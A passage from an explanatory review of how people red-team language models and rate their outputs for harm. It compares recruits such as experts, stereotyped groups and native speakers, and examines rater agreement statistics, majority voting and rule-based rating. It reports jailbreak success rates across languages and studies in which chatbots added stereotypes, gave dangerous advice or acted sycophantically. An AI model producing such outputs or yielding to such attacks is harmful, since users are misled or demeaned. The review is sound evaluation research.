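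A higher success rate also doesn't mean wider coverage, because a worked example can lead to near-copies, as the crowdworkers' templates did. Red-teamers given an example might succeed in 22 of 100 attacks but find only one kind of harm, while those without one might succeed in only 14 but find eight kinds. Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms in an area is evidence about the instructions as well as the system, and they want organisers to publish the instructions with the results.

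### Domain experts

Later evidence adds to Anthropic's concern that crowdworkers may not be able to judge technical answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings for equivalent dangerous prompts differed by up to 100 points when only the wording changed. The raters seem to have judged how dangerous the text sounded rather than what someone could do with it.

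This is a good reason to doubt lay ratings of technical content, but it doesn't show how much better experts would do, and there is less evidence on that. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which medical professionals found critical clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. STAR used medical professionals as raters but did not report how their judgements compared with those of lay raters on the same conversations.

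Organisers also have to decide which experts are relevant. For conversations with people in distress, developers have turned to mental health professionals. Lutz and Weyl (2026) argue in *Red teaming with faith leaders* that this choice may be culturally specific, since most people in the world rely on other kinds of community support in a crisis. A psychologist and a priest might well object to different things in the same reply.

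### People whom the harm targets

Kim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group often stereotyped as less able. After a short training session, each spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, reproduce the stereotype. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

Many participants drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, based an attack on how parents in competitive neighbourhoods talk about tutors from regional universities. The chatbot added its own remarks about the tutor's shabby looks and unconfident speech. The researchers counted 17 cases in which a chatbot introduced this kind of bias unprompted, which is a more serious failure than repeating an insult the user has just typed.

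In 27 cases, a chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Some replies advised participants to overcome it through their own efforts, and participants consistently judged these replies harmful. Outsiders might have read this advice as realistic and encouraging, but none took part, so the study cannot show what they would have missed.

The work upset many participants. Kim and colleagues gave them questionnaires before and after the task and reported the changes as Cohen's d, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Distress rose by 1.08 and negative emotion by about 1.0, both large effects. Participants also became more conscious of stigma (0.71) and rated their group's standing lower (0.47), although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. One participant described feeling ashamed of having to steer a chatbot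 into saying that students like them were inferior.

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support, even though they had screened out applicants with signs of trauma, monitored people for distress, and promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. Most participants still said they would take part again, and 14 wanted more time. Several felt they were helping to protect other people from the same stereotype.

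The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of reading insults about one's own group from that of reading harmful text in general. It also did not follow up with participants, which matters for people who might do this work every day. Kim and colleagues suggest rewarding participants for recording safe replies too, so that their success does not depend on the chatbot demeaning them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* treats red-teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue and looks for protections in jobs with similar strains, including acting, conflict photography and content moderation.

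### Speakers of other languages

Most red-teaming is in English (*Anecdoctoring*, 2025). Translating English prompts is the cheapest way to cover other languages, but it can make a model seem safer than it is. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes translated prompts that kept English names, and this mix of languages made the tests less effective. It recommends rewriting prompts for each culture, although this makes results harder to compare across languages.

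*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) compares how often native speakers and an automated system using machine-translated prompts could jailbreak models, or get them past their safeguards. The native speakers got harmful responses 75.8% of the time, and the automated system 59.8%. The gap was 20 percentage points in Afrikaans, but there was no significant difference in Kiswahili, where only one person took part. The automated system had less success in isiXhosa and isiZulu, probably because poor translations garbled the requests. A developer who saw only the automated results might have concluded that the models were safer in these languages.

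Much of the native speakers' advantage over the automated system may come from adapting better as a conversation goes on, rather than from knowing the language and culture. People also beat the system in English, by 88.1% to 72.7%, and that gap of about 15 points is almost as large as the overall gap of 16.

Language had little effect in another experiment. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measured how much of an illicit task AI agents completed under automated attacks in English, French, Hindi and Telugu. One model scored 67.9% in English and between 68.7% and 71.2% in the other languages when the attacker also planned in those languages. Another scored 47.0% in English and between 44.5% and 47.9% in the others.

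These results are compatible if language matters more for some harms than for others. A fraudulent task is much the same in French and Hindi, but an insult may make sense in only one of them. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), at the AI testing company Giskard, had 247 people classify which stereotypes produced by language models were harmful. The harmful ones were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region. Native speakers are probably most useful for finding such harms, which an English-speaking organiser may not know to include in the brief.

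In Singapore's first red-teaming challenge, in late 2024, local experts helped IMDA choose three kinds of bias to target for each country. The experts then tested four models and produced more than 1,000 successful prompts in English and regional languages. According to IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), checking these prompts was slow because annotators had to be fluent in both English and the regional language.

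### Public events

After the experts had finished, IMDA opened the challenge to the public online, and over 300 people from seven countries joined, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. Events like this can reach people a company would never think to hire, and they can also cover different topics. At DEF CON, 9% of the sampled conversations were about mathematics, a subject that barely came up in Anthropic's exercise or STAR. That figure includes all attempts, whether or not they exposed a real failure.

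Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that the events also educated the public by giving people practice at watching for failures while using AI systems. But organisers invited the public to test only systems that companies had already built. Participants could report that a chatbot gave bad advice to people in a crisis, for example, but they had no say in whether the company built it for that purpose. Singh and colleagues want developers to draw on people's everyday experience of harm much earlier, while the design can still change.

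## How far do people agree that an output is harmful?

Developers want a rater's verdict to depend on the output, not on who read it. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, the reviewers' yes/no judgements reached a kappa of 0.55. Recent figures range from 0.09 to 0.94. Much of that variation comes from which outputs the raters saw and how the researchers calculated agreement, so a figure means little without those details.

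### Judging prompts and judging responses

In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) tested how three language models treat disabled people. Their team at Microsoft wrote 175 prompts, roughly half adversarial and half everyday questions. Some of the models' answers were physically dangerous, such as advice to a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Others were harmful in subtler ways, such as by treating the user with pity.

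Four raters with experience of disability scored the harmfulness of every prompt from 1 to 5, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.63. Two of them then judged each of the 525 responses harmful or safe, and kappa averaged only 0.31. The pairs agreed on 73% of responses, but given how often they judged responses harmful, they would have agreed on about 61% by chance.

Raters scored the prompts on a scale but answered a yes/no question about the responses, so the gap between 0.63 and 0.31 doesn't prove that responses are twice as hard to judge. The raters' median scores for the prompts ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). People who agree on the order can still disagree about where "safe" ends and "harmful" begins, and with yes/no answers, even a small difference of opinion can count as complete disagreement.

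Agreement also varied with the kind of harm. Raters agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, while kappa was only 0.18 for erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters) and 0.09 for pity. Kim, Tanase and Mallon conclude that disabled people disagree about what counts as pity, and that vague guidelines did not cause the low agreement, since the same guidelines produced agreement on other harms. But agreement on other harms doesn't rule out vague guidelines as a cause, because the same guidelines can be clear about physical harm and vague about pity.

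The first two raters agreed on 382 of the 525 responses and judged 67 of those (17.5%) harmful. A fifth rater adjudicated the other 143 and judged 57 of them harmful, which raised the reported harm rate to 23.6% (124 of 525). A developer who dropped the disputed responses would therefore have lost almost half of the harmful ones. Even 23.6% may be too low, because the adjudicator was a red-teaming expert without experience of disability and flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the harm.

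### Refusals, clear cases and the choice of statistic

A study from the data company Appen found much higher agreement. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 26 red-teamers write 726 prompts, half with images and half without, and sent them to four models. Seventeen raters scored the responses from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). Alpha was 0.80 overall, but ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses to 0.82 for GPT-4o's.

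Van Doren and Ford attributed Claude's low agreement figure to refusals. Raters who gave a 1 also had to mark whether the model had refused outright, and more than half of the disagreements about Claude were between an outright refusal and a harmless reply. Counting the two as different ratings lowers agreement even though nobody in those cases thought the response was harmful.

The follow-up study makes refusals a less convincing explanation. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same prompts to the models' successors and published refusal counts for both generations. Raters had marked 63% of their GPT-4o ratings as outright refusals, against 13% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the model with the most refusals also had the highest agreement. (The paper's text describes Claude as refusing most, which contradicts its table.) A flat "I can't help with that"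 is easy to recognise, and many such replies probably raise agreement. Half-refusals that offer some harmless help are harder to classify.

Ford and colleagues also reported three measures of agreement side by side. The table shows five of their eight models.

| Model | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
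| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Raters agreed far more about Pixtral than about either Claude model when agreement was measured by alpha, but far less when it was measured by exact agreement or AC2. Alpha compares the raters' disagreements with the overall spread of ratings. The ratings of Pixtral's responses covered the whole scale, so raters who gave neighbouring scores still looked consistent. When nearly every rating is a 1 or a 2, a one-point difference takes up much of the spread, and alpha drops.

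GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same share of harmless ratings but very different alphas, which measure agreement between raters. For GPT-4o, 15% of ratings were "moderately harmful" or worse and 4% were "mildly harmful", compared with 8% and 11% for Claude. GPT-4o's failures were apparently blatant, which made them easier for raters to agree on.

AC2, which the statistician Kilem Gwet developed for lopsided ratings, corrects for chance in another way. As the ratings become more lopsided, kappa attributes more of the agreement to guessing, whereas Gwet's formula attributes less. For a yes/no judgement, if raters flag a share *q* of outputs, it sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*). In the earlier example of two raters who each flagged 10 of 100 outputs, agreement was 90% and kappa was 0.44, but Gwet's version gives

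(0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.88.

Both raters flagged only five of the 15 outputs that either one flagged. The figure of 0.88 fairly describes how often their verdicts match, but it is of little use to a developer who needs to know whether raters notice the same harms.

Alpha can differ widely between analyses of the same ratings. Both Appen papers analysed the same 47,408 ratings for the four older models, but alpha for Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 0.53 in the first paper to 0.28 in the second, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.82 to 0.94. The difference presumably comes from how alpha was calculated, such as whether a refusal counted as its own step on the scale.

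Pooling groups of raters can also lower alpha much more than it lowers exact agreement. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), nine people rated harm in US English and nine in Mexican Spanish. Exact agreement was 71% within the English group and 66% overall, but alpha fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

### Why raters disagree

Low agreement can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. Researchers have studied these causes most closely with DICES, a public collection of safety ratings that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built at Google and two British universities (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, but for the main part of DICES, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar concerns, and a single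 "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the United States and India.

To exclude careless raters, Aroyo and colleagues discarded the work of 19 of the 123, including people who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), who analysed both parts of DICES in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one of the warning signs. A careful rater with unusual views would also disagree often, so the team checked each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone.

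Unclear instructions can also make careful raters disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the rules each DICES rater was following from that rater's labels. They listed concepts that might matter, such as "the model asks a follow-up question", and had a language model mark which appeared in each conversation. A program then searched for short rules that reproduced each rater's labels, such as "unsafe if concepts A and B both appear". The researchers compared these rules with rules derived from safety experts' labels.

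In one study, some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot had replied safely and the instructions asked only about the reply. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes what may be the same mistake in newer data. One person flagged 161 prompt-response pairs and another flagged 103, and most of the disagreement concerned safe responses to malicious prompts.

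Other DICES raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a hateful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them. Oesterling and colleagues recommend training raters better where they misread the task and clarifying the policy where its wording is open to interpretation.

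It is often hard to tell these cases apart. A rater who flags a pleasant reply to a racist user may have misread the instructions, or may believe that staying pleasant is itself harmful, and the inferred rules aren't enough to determine which. Each person's rules are also inferred from only 350 labels, so some may be coincidences. The method did pass a simpler test. When the researchers told one language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the inferred rules correctly reflected the difference.

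Some items are borderline. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write versions of the same request at eleven levels of harm, then selected 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred people rated every prompt from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle, such as a scholarly-sounding question about self-harm. Raters for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) likewise agreed most at the two ends of a four-point scale. Their kappa was 0.55 on prompts chosen because an automated safety filter had got similar ones wrong.

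Low agreement on a set like this is weak evidence about the raters' competence. A project can also raise its agreement by filling the set with easy cases, such as bomb recipes and weather questions, without its raters getting any better at the cases where a developer needs help.

### Differences between groups

Raters may also disagree because their values or experiences differ. Homan and colleagues give an example from DICES in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this reply unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters, so a majority vote would have rated it safe in the first group and unsafe in the second.

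The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and such gaps were not typical. They fitted statistical models to about 100,000 ratings from 252 people, adjusting for how bad each conversation was and how strict each rater was. Neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect on the ratings, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to find a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. But adding such combinations barely improved the model. The share of variation attributed to measured characteristics rose from 28.1% to 29.7%. Some groups were also very small, with ten Indigenous raters and 24 in the category that included East Asian women and men.

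The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but is inconsistent about its direction. According to the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a figure caption, "unsafe" ratings fell with age. Readers would need to check the data before relying on this result.

Several of the same researchers later extended the approach to AI-generated images. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people to rate 1,000 images and their prompts. The raters came from 30 groups, each defined by a combination of gender, age and ethnicity. Agreement was low, at 0.24, partly because the team had favoured images that earlier raters had disagreed about.

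This time gender and ethnicity did matter on their own, though only slightly. A woman gave a higher harm score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The largest ethnic difference was between Black and White raters, with a probability of 0.57, while the youngest and oldest raters barely differed (0.503). All these differences were smaller when raters judged how harmful *other people* would find an image.

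Rastogi and colleagues also divided agreement within each group by agreement between that group and everyone else. The ratio was 1.39 for Black raters under 28, so they agreed with one another more than with other raters. Most groups had ratios close to 1, and few differences remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. A person's demographic group is therefore a weak predictor of how they will rate a typical image.

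Other studies are also consistent with small average effects. In Li and colleagues' data, characteristics of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, whereas raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% with interactions between traits included. The researchers had deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were, which increased the share that prompts explained. Race and religion were not useful predictors by themselves, but raters who had experienced online abuse or often used social media tended to give higher harm ratings. Ford and colleagues found no significant effect of age or gender, but with 17 raters in one round and 12 in the other, they could have detected only large effects.

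Experience may be a better basis than census categories for choosing raters. Each DisaBench rater gave the highest harm scores to the categories closest to their own disability. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's STAR exercise, members of the group that a conversation targeted found more hate speech than outsiders did.

### Do raters have stable opinions?

All of this assumes that each rater has an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt this is always true. They cite a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Other people form a view only when asked, based on whatever the wording brings to mind.

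To test whether individuals rate harm consistently, the researchers searched the existing PluriHarms data for prompts with similar meanings. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, which gave 281 cases in which one person had rated both versions. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other on the 100-point scale in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, but raters rated it more than 15 points less harmful than the other in 7.9% of cases.

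Three pairs is a very small sample, and the researchers themselves decided what counted as "equivalent". But ratings can vary even when the text is identical. In a separate dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random inconsistencies in rating do not cancel out across raters. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who had passed attention checks and raters' backgrounds did not predict it.

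The scale itself could also produce part of this result. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 will rarely give the same item two ratings 15 points apart, however little thought goes into them. Choosing consistent raters may therefore mean choosing harsh ones. The experiment is good evidence for showing raters some items twice, but weaker evidence for excluding everyone who rates them inconsistently.

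### Majority votes

Most projects reduce split ratings to a single label by majority vote. DisaBench shows how much it can matter how raters' disagreements are handled. The rates below are calculated from its published counts.

| Treatment of the 143 disputed responses | Harmful responses | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful only if both raters flagged it | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Leave disputed responses out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
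| Ask an adjudicator | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| Harmful if either rater flagged it | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

A company that had promised not to release a model with a harm rate above 20% could release these models under the first two rules but not under the others.

Much of the disagreement between raters is noise, and this is the best argument for treating it as such. Raters misread tasks, lose concentration and react to wording. If five raters each have an independent 80% chance of being right, their majority is right 94% of the time. A company also has to decide whether to release a model, and if it applies one policy to all its users, it needs one reading of that policy. Ghafouri and colleagues don't defend majority voting, but their evidence supports part of this case. Someone who keeps every rating may mistake the effects of wording for real differences of opinion.

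Majority voting removes only the errors that raters don't share. In the DICES dataset, over 100 raters judged each conversation, but their majority verdict still differed from that of the safety experts on 34% of conversations. Only the experts saw a problem in 30% of conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. More raters from the same crowd would not have closed that gap. The experts wrote the rating guidelines, so they probably knew the policy better, but that doesn't make them better judges of what hurts users.

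Researchers who want to keep the whole distribution, including Li and colleagues and Aroyo and colleagues, argue that a split can show a real difference in how people experience an output. Their strongest practical point is that the majority label can still be calculated from the distribution, but not the reverse. Suppose that 40% of raters flag every reply from one chatbot and nobody flags any reply from a second. By majority vote, both have a harm rate of zero. If the 40% are mostly from one group, the first chatbot's developer would be releasing a product that this group consistently finds harmful.

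Keeping the distribution requires more raters, since three are too few to show whether 10% or 40% of people would object. Someone also still has to decide what share of objections should block a release, and that share might reasonably be lower for advice about overdoses than for rude jokes. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that an objection from any group counts. The added rules can only make an output less acceptable. A developer who followed this approach would miss fewer harms but would also block more answers that most people consider fine, including some that a rater flagged by mistake.

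Developers also need raters' written reasons, because the same split can justify opposite decisions. If 30% of raters flag a medical answer because they recognised a dangerous drug interaction, the developer should fix it, even though the other 70% saw nothing wrong. If they flagged it because the user had asked something offensive, the answer can stay. STAR collected written reasons, but most projects do not.

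## Are questions about specific risks more reliable than one overall rating?

Two raters may give the same output different overall ratings for several reasons. One may have noticed a harm that the other missed, or both may have noticed it but only one thought the answer was useful enough to make up for it. The overall ratings don't show which happened, so many projects ask separately about risk dimensions, which are named kinds or aspects of harm, such as hate speech, dangerous advice or severity.

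Whether specific questions make ratings more reliable depends on how the organisers split up the overall rating. Raters agreed more in one experiment when they judged harm and helpfulness separately, and in another when they checked short rules instead of answering a general question about harm. But when a project has many overlapping categories, raters often disagree about which one applies, even if they all see that something is wrong.

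### What an overall rating hides

An overall rating leaves raters to decide for themselves how much each harm counts and how far a helpful or polite answer makes up for harm. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot how to lose weight before a wedding in two weeks. The reply is cheerful and mostly sensible, but it recommends five days without food and jokes that people from the user's country can never resist a buffet. Two raters, Ana and Ben, score it from 1 to 5, where 5 means the most severe harm on the harm scale and the most helpful on the helpfulness scale.

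| Question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| How harmful is the reply overall? | 4 | 2 |
| How dangerous is the advice? | 4 | 4 |
| How harmful is the stereotype? | 3 | 1 |
| How helpful is the reply? | 2 | 4 |

Ana and Ben agree about the danger of the fast, but a developer who saw only their overall ratings might conclude that they disagree. Ben lowered his rating because most of the plan was useful, while Ana gave no credit for that and counted the joke as a second harm. With the separate answers, the developer can remove the fasting advice at once and then decide whether the policy should cover such jokes.

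Separate questions take longer to answer and give raters more chances to disagree. Ana and Ben disagreed on the single overall question and on two of the three specific ones. Splitting the question made their disagreement easier to understand but did not reduce it.

### Sparrow's rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes an unusually direct test of specific questions against a general one. The test used Sparrow, a now-obsolete DeepMind chatbot trained to answer factual questions with evidence from web searches. Its developers wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening," and a rater could check each rule without knowing the others.

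A red-teamer saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had. Answers ranged from "definitely" broken to "definitely" followed, with "unsure" in the middle. The researchers discarded the "unsure" answers and reduced the rest to yes or no.

The comparison used 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot. In 538 of these, red-teamers tried to make the chatbot break one assigned rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it break a general rule against any statement that could be considered harmful, which listed the specific rules as examples. Other people then checked every conversation against every rule, including the general one. For each conversation, two people checked each rule, and nobody checked more than five rules.

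The researchers merged the answers about specific harms into one verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any of those rules. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for this merged verdict (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general harm rule (0.29 to 0.46). The intervals do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Clearer questions are a more likely explanation, but the two verdicts also cover different things. Several of Sparrow's harm rules forbid the chatbot from pretending to be human, for instance by claiming to have a body or feelings. Such claims are easy to spot, and they were also common. In the wider data that the researchers collected for training, raters found a violation in 41% of their checks for feelings and opinions, but in only 9% of checks for threats. A rater asked about "harm" may reasonably ignore a chatbot's claim to enjoy music. Part of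 the higher agreement may therefore come from adding easy questions.

Merging the answers can also hide disagreement. If one rater finds a reply insulting but not stereotyped, and another finds the reverse, they disagree on both rules but agree that the chatbot broke a rule. So agreement on the merged verdict can be higher than agreement on any single rule. Sparrow also had more than five harm rules, so each merged verdict must have drawn on several people's answers, while each general verdict came from one person.

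Raters' agreement varied by rule. It was near the middle of the range for the general harm rule and low for some of the subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions (small, often indirect slights against a group). Glaese and colleagues thought better instructions and training might help. DisaBench's raters showed a similar pattern, agreeing much more on physical harm than on pity.

Red-teamers assigned a specific rule were also more likely to get the chatbot to break it than those trying to elicit harmful responses in general. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, even though the general instructions listed it as an example. Red-teamers evidently pay less attention to a harm listed as an example than to one they are asked to look for.

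Another reason the researchers kept the answers separate was to train programs that detect violations. They trained one program to judge each rule individually and another to judge only whether the chatbot had broken any rule. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, the rule-by-rule program ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the other. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The programs also differed in design, so separate labels may not explain the whole gap.

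In another task, Sparrow's raters made an overall judgement by choosing the best of three replies. Excluding ties, two raters picked the same reply 67% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance, and alpha was 0.44. This alpha is slightly higher than the 0.37 for the general harm rule, so a broad question isn't always less reliable than a narrower one, although the tasks and conversations were different.

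Many of the people who chose between replies had never done the rule-checking task, and Glaese and colleagues suspected that some of them picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it. Two raters can easily agree that a clear, confident answer about medicine is the best of three if neither considers whether a chatbot should give medical advice.

### Separating harm from helpfulness

The case for asking about specific risks separately is strongest when two goals conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal is less harmful, but a detailed answer does more of what the user asked. A rater who can give only one overall rating has to decide which goal matters more, and another rater may decide differently even if both understood the replies correctly.

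In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) at Peking University had crowdworkers compare pairs of replies in two ways. In one, the workers said which reply was more helpful and, separately, which was less harmful. In the other, they gave one combined preference for replies from the same round of data collection. The table also shows what kappa would be if two workers had a 50% chance of agreeing by luck.

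| Judgement | Agreement | Kappa if chance agreement is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One combined preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness only | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Safety only | 66.53% | 0.33 |

Researchers also inspected 10% of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but under 80% of the combined ones. However, separate judgements raised agreement between workers on safety by only about five percentage points, and two workers still disagreed on one pair in three.

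This experiment supports separating two goals, but it does not test splitting harm into many kinds. The safety judgement was still an overall one, because a worker comparing an insult with advice on committing fraud had to decide for themselves which was worse. Workers also checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. But the agreement figures measure how often workers preferred the same reply, so they don't show whether the 14-part check was more reliable than asking "Is this safe?"

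*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset by an overlapping group of researchers, comes closer to a direct comparison. It contains both combined and separate preferences for the same pairs of replies. The researchers used these to train three small chatbots and measured how often each one beat its original version.

| Chatbot | Less harmful, combined / separate | More helpful, combined / separate |
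|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 86.1% / 86.5% | 81.4% / 87.3% |
| Alpaca 2 | 88.6% / 94.0% | 84.3% / 87.4% |
| Alpaca 3 | 86.8% / 92.5% | 82.5% / 87.8% |

The separate preferences gave better results in every case, though for Alpaca 1 the difference in harm was tiny. However, Ji and colleagues also changed the training method. They used Safe RLHF, which treats harm as a limit to stay under, with the separate preferences, and ordinary RLHF with the combined ones. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the raters' answers. It also measures how useful the answers were for training, not whether two raters gave the same ones.

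Overall ratings can be moderately reliable even with vague instructions. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 computer science students to rate the "quality" of chatbot replies from 1 to 5 and deliberately did not define the word. Half the conversations came from Anthropic's harmlessness data and half from its helpfulness data. The students' agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48. It was 0.43 when the same students said which of two replies was better and by how much.

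The students disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats, though. Dsouza and Kovatchev counted an item as ambiguous if two students' scores were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only about 25%. They concluded that disagreement depends more on how the question is asked than on the item. If so, new questions may settle some disagreements and create others. But the students did not answer the same question twice, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's harm ratings can shift even when the text is identical. Some of the difference between the formats may therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

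### Splitting harm into many categories

Raters who use a long list of harms have to decide whether an output is harmful and which category each harm belongs in. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), two researchers at Cisco, tried to make the second decision easier. They wrote a separate document defining each category in detail, with required elements, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document runs to more than 300 lines.

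Human annotators used these documents to label 392 conversations from a safety benchmark. The table shows how often three of them disagreed on whether someone in the conversation was trying to cause or obtain a given kind of harm. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Category | Conversations without a unanimous answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9 | 2.3% |
| Harassment | 17 | 4.3% |
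| Non-violent crime | 118 | 30.1% |

The non-violent crime category ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacture, so even a detailed definition leaves much to interpret. The low figure for hate speech is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark has no hate speech category and there were probably few examples to disagree about.

Berlin and Swanda then looked at 91 cases in which most of the human raters disagreed with most of a group of language models that had read the same definitions. They found two common mistakes among the raters. Some reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the written test. Others chose only one category when several applied, for example labelling a conversation as financial harm but not also as non-violent crime.

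If raters must file each output under one category, they can disagree on the label even when they saw the same problem. Suppose Ana labels a scam as financial harm and Ben labels it as non-violent crime. They agree that the output is harmful and why, but their labels differ on both categories. If the developer counts only unanimous labels, neither total includes the scam.

The annotators in this study were supposed to judge each category independently, so allowing several labels does not by itself solve the problem. A form that requires a yes or no for every category would make omissions harder. But it would also require raters to apply many long definitions to each conversation, and the researchers argue that definitions of this length already exceed what a person can keep in mind. Their experiment had no overall rating for comparison, so it shows how detailed questions can fail but not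 that a general one would do better.

Categories can also overlap by design. The PKU-SafeRLHF data have 19, including "economic crime" and "white-collar crime", which had a correlation of 0.55. Ji and colleagues found that the more finely they divided harms, the harder it was to keep the categories distinct, and that their annotators labelled some replies inconsistently. A program they trained on the labels was right 93% of the time about whether a reply was safe and 85% of the time about severity, but it got the full set of categories exactly right only 71.3% of the time. Matching all 19 categories exactly is hard, but the researchers attributed some of the errors to human bias and to overlap between the categories.

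### Agreement on severity but not on reasons

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and separated the severity of a failure from the reasons for it. Three people gave conversations two scores from 1 (pass) to 4 (severe failure), one for sycophancy and one for whether the chatbot responded properly to the user's feelings. They also listed which rules the chatbot had broken, out of seven for sycophancy and three for feelings.

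| Measure of agreement between two raters | Sycophancy | Response to feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Scores within one point | 91.9% | 95.3% |
| Weighted kappa for the scores | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Overlap in the rules cited | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Overlap when the two scores matched | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The overlap is the number of rules that both raters cited divided by the number that either cited. If Ana cites two rules and Ben cites only one of them, the overlap is 0.5. The figures leave out pairs in which neither rater cited a rule.

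Being within one point is a lenient test on a four-point scale, since raters who picked scores at random would pass it 62.5% of the time. The raters gave exactly the same score in only 53% to 55% of cases. These results are therefore weak evidence that people can judge severity reliably but cannot explain their judgements.

The two results are also linked, because a score of 1 means that the chatbot broke no rule. If Ana gives a 1 and Ben gives a 2, their scores are within one point, but their overlap is zero because Ben has to cite a rule and Ana cites none. Much of the low overlap therefore repeats the raters' disagreement about whether the chatbot failed at all. The sycophancy figures imply that when at least one rater saw a failure, the two gave the same score at most about 28% of the time (0.229 / 0.828). The higher exact agreement across all conversations must come largely from those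 that both raters passed.

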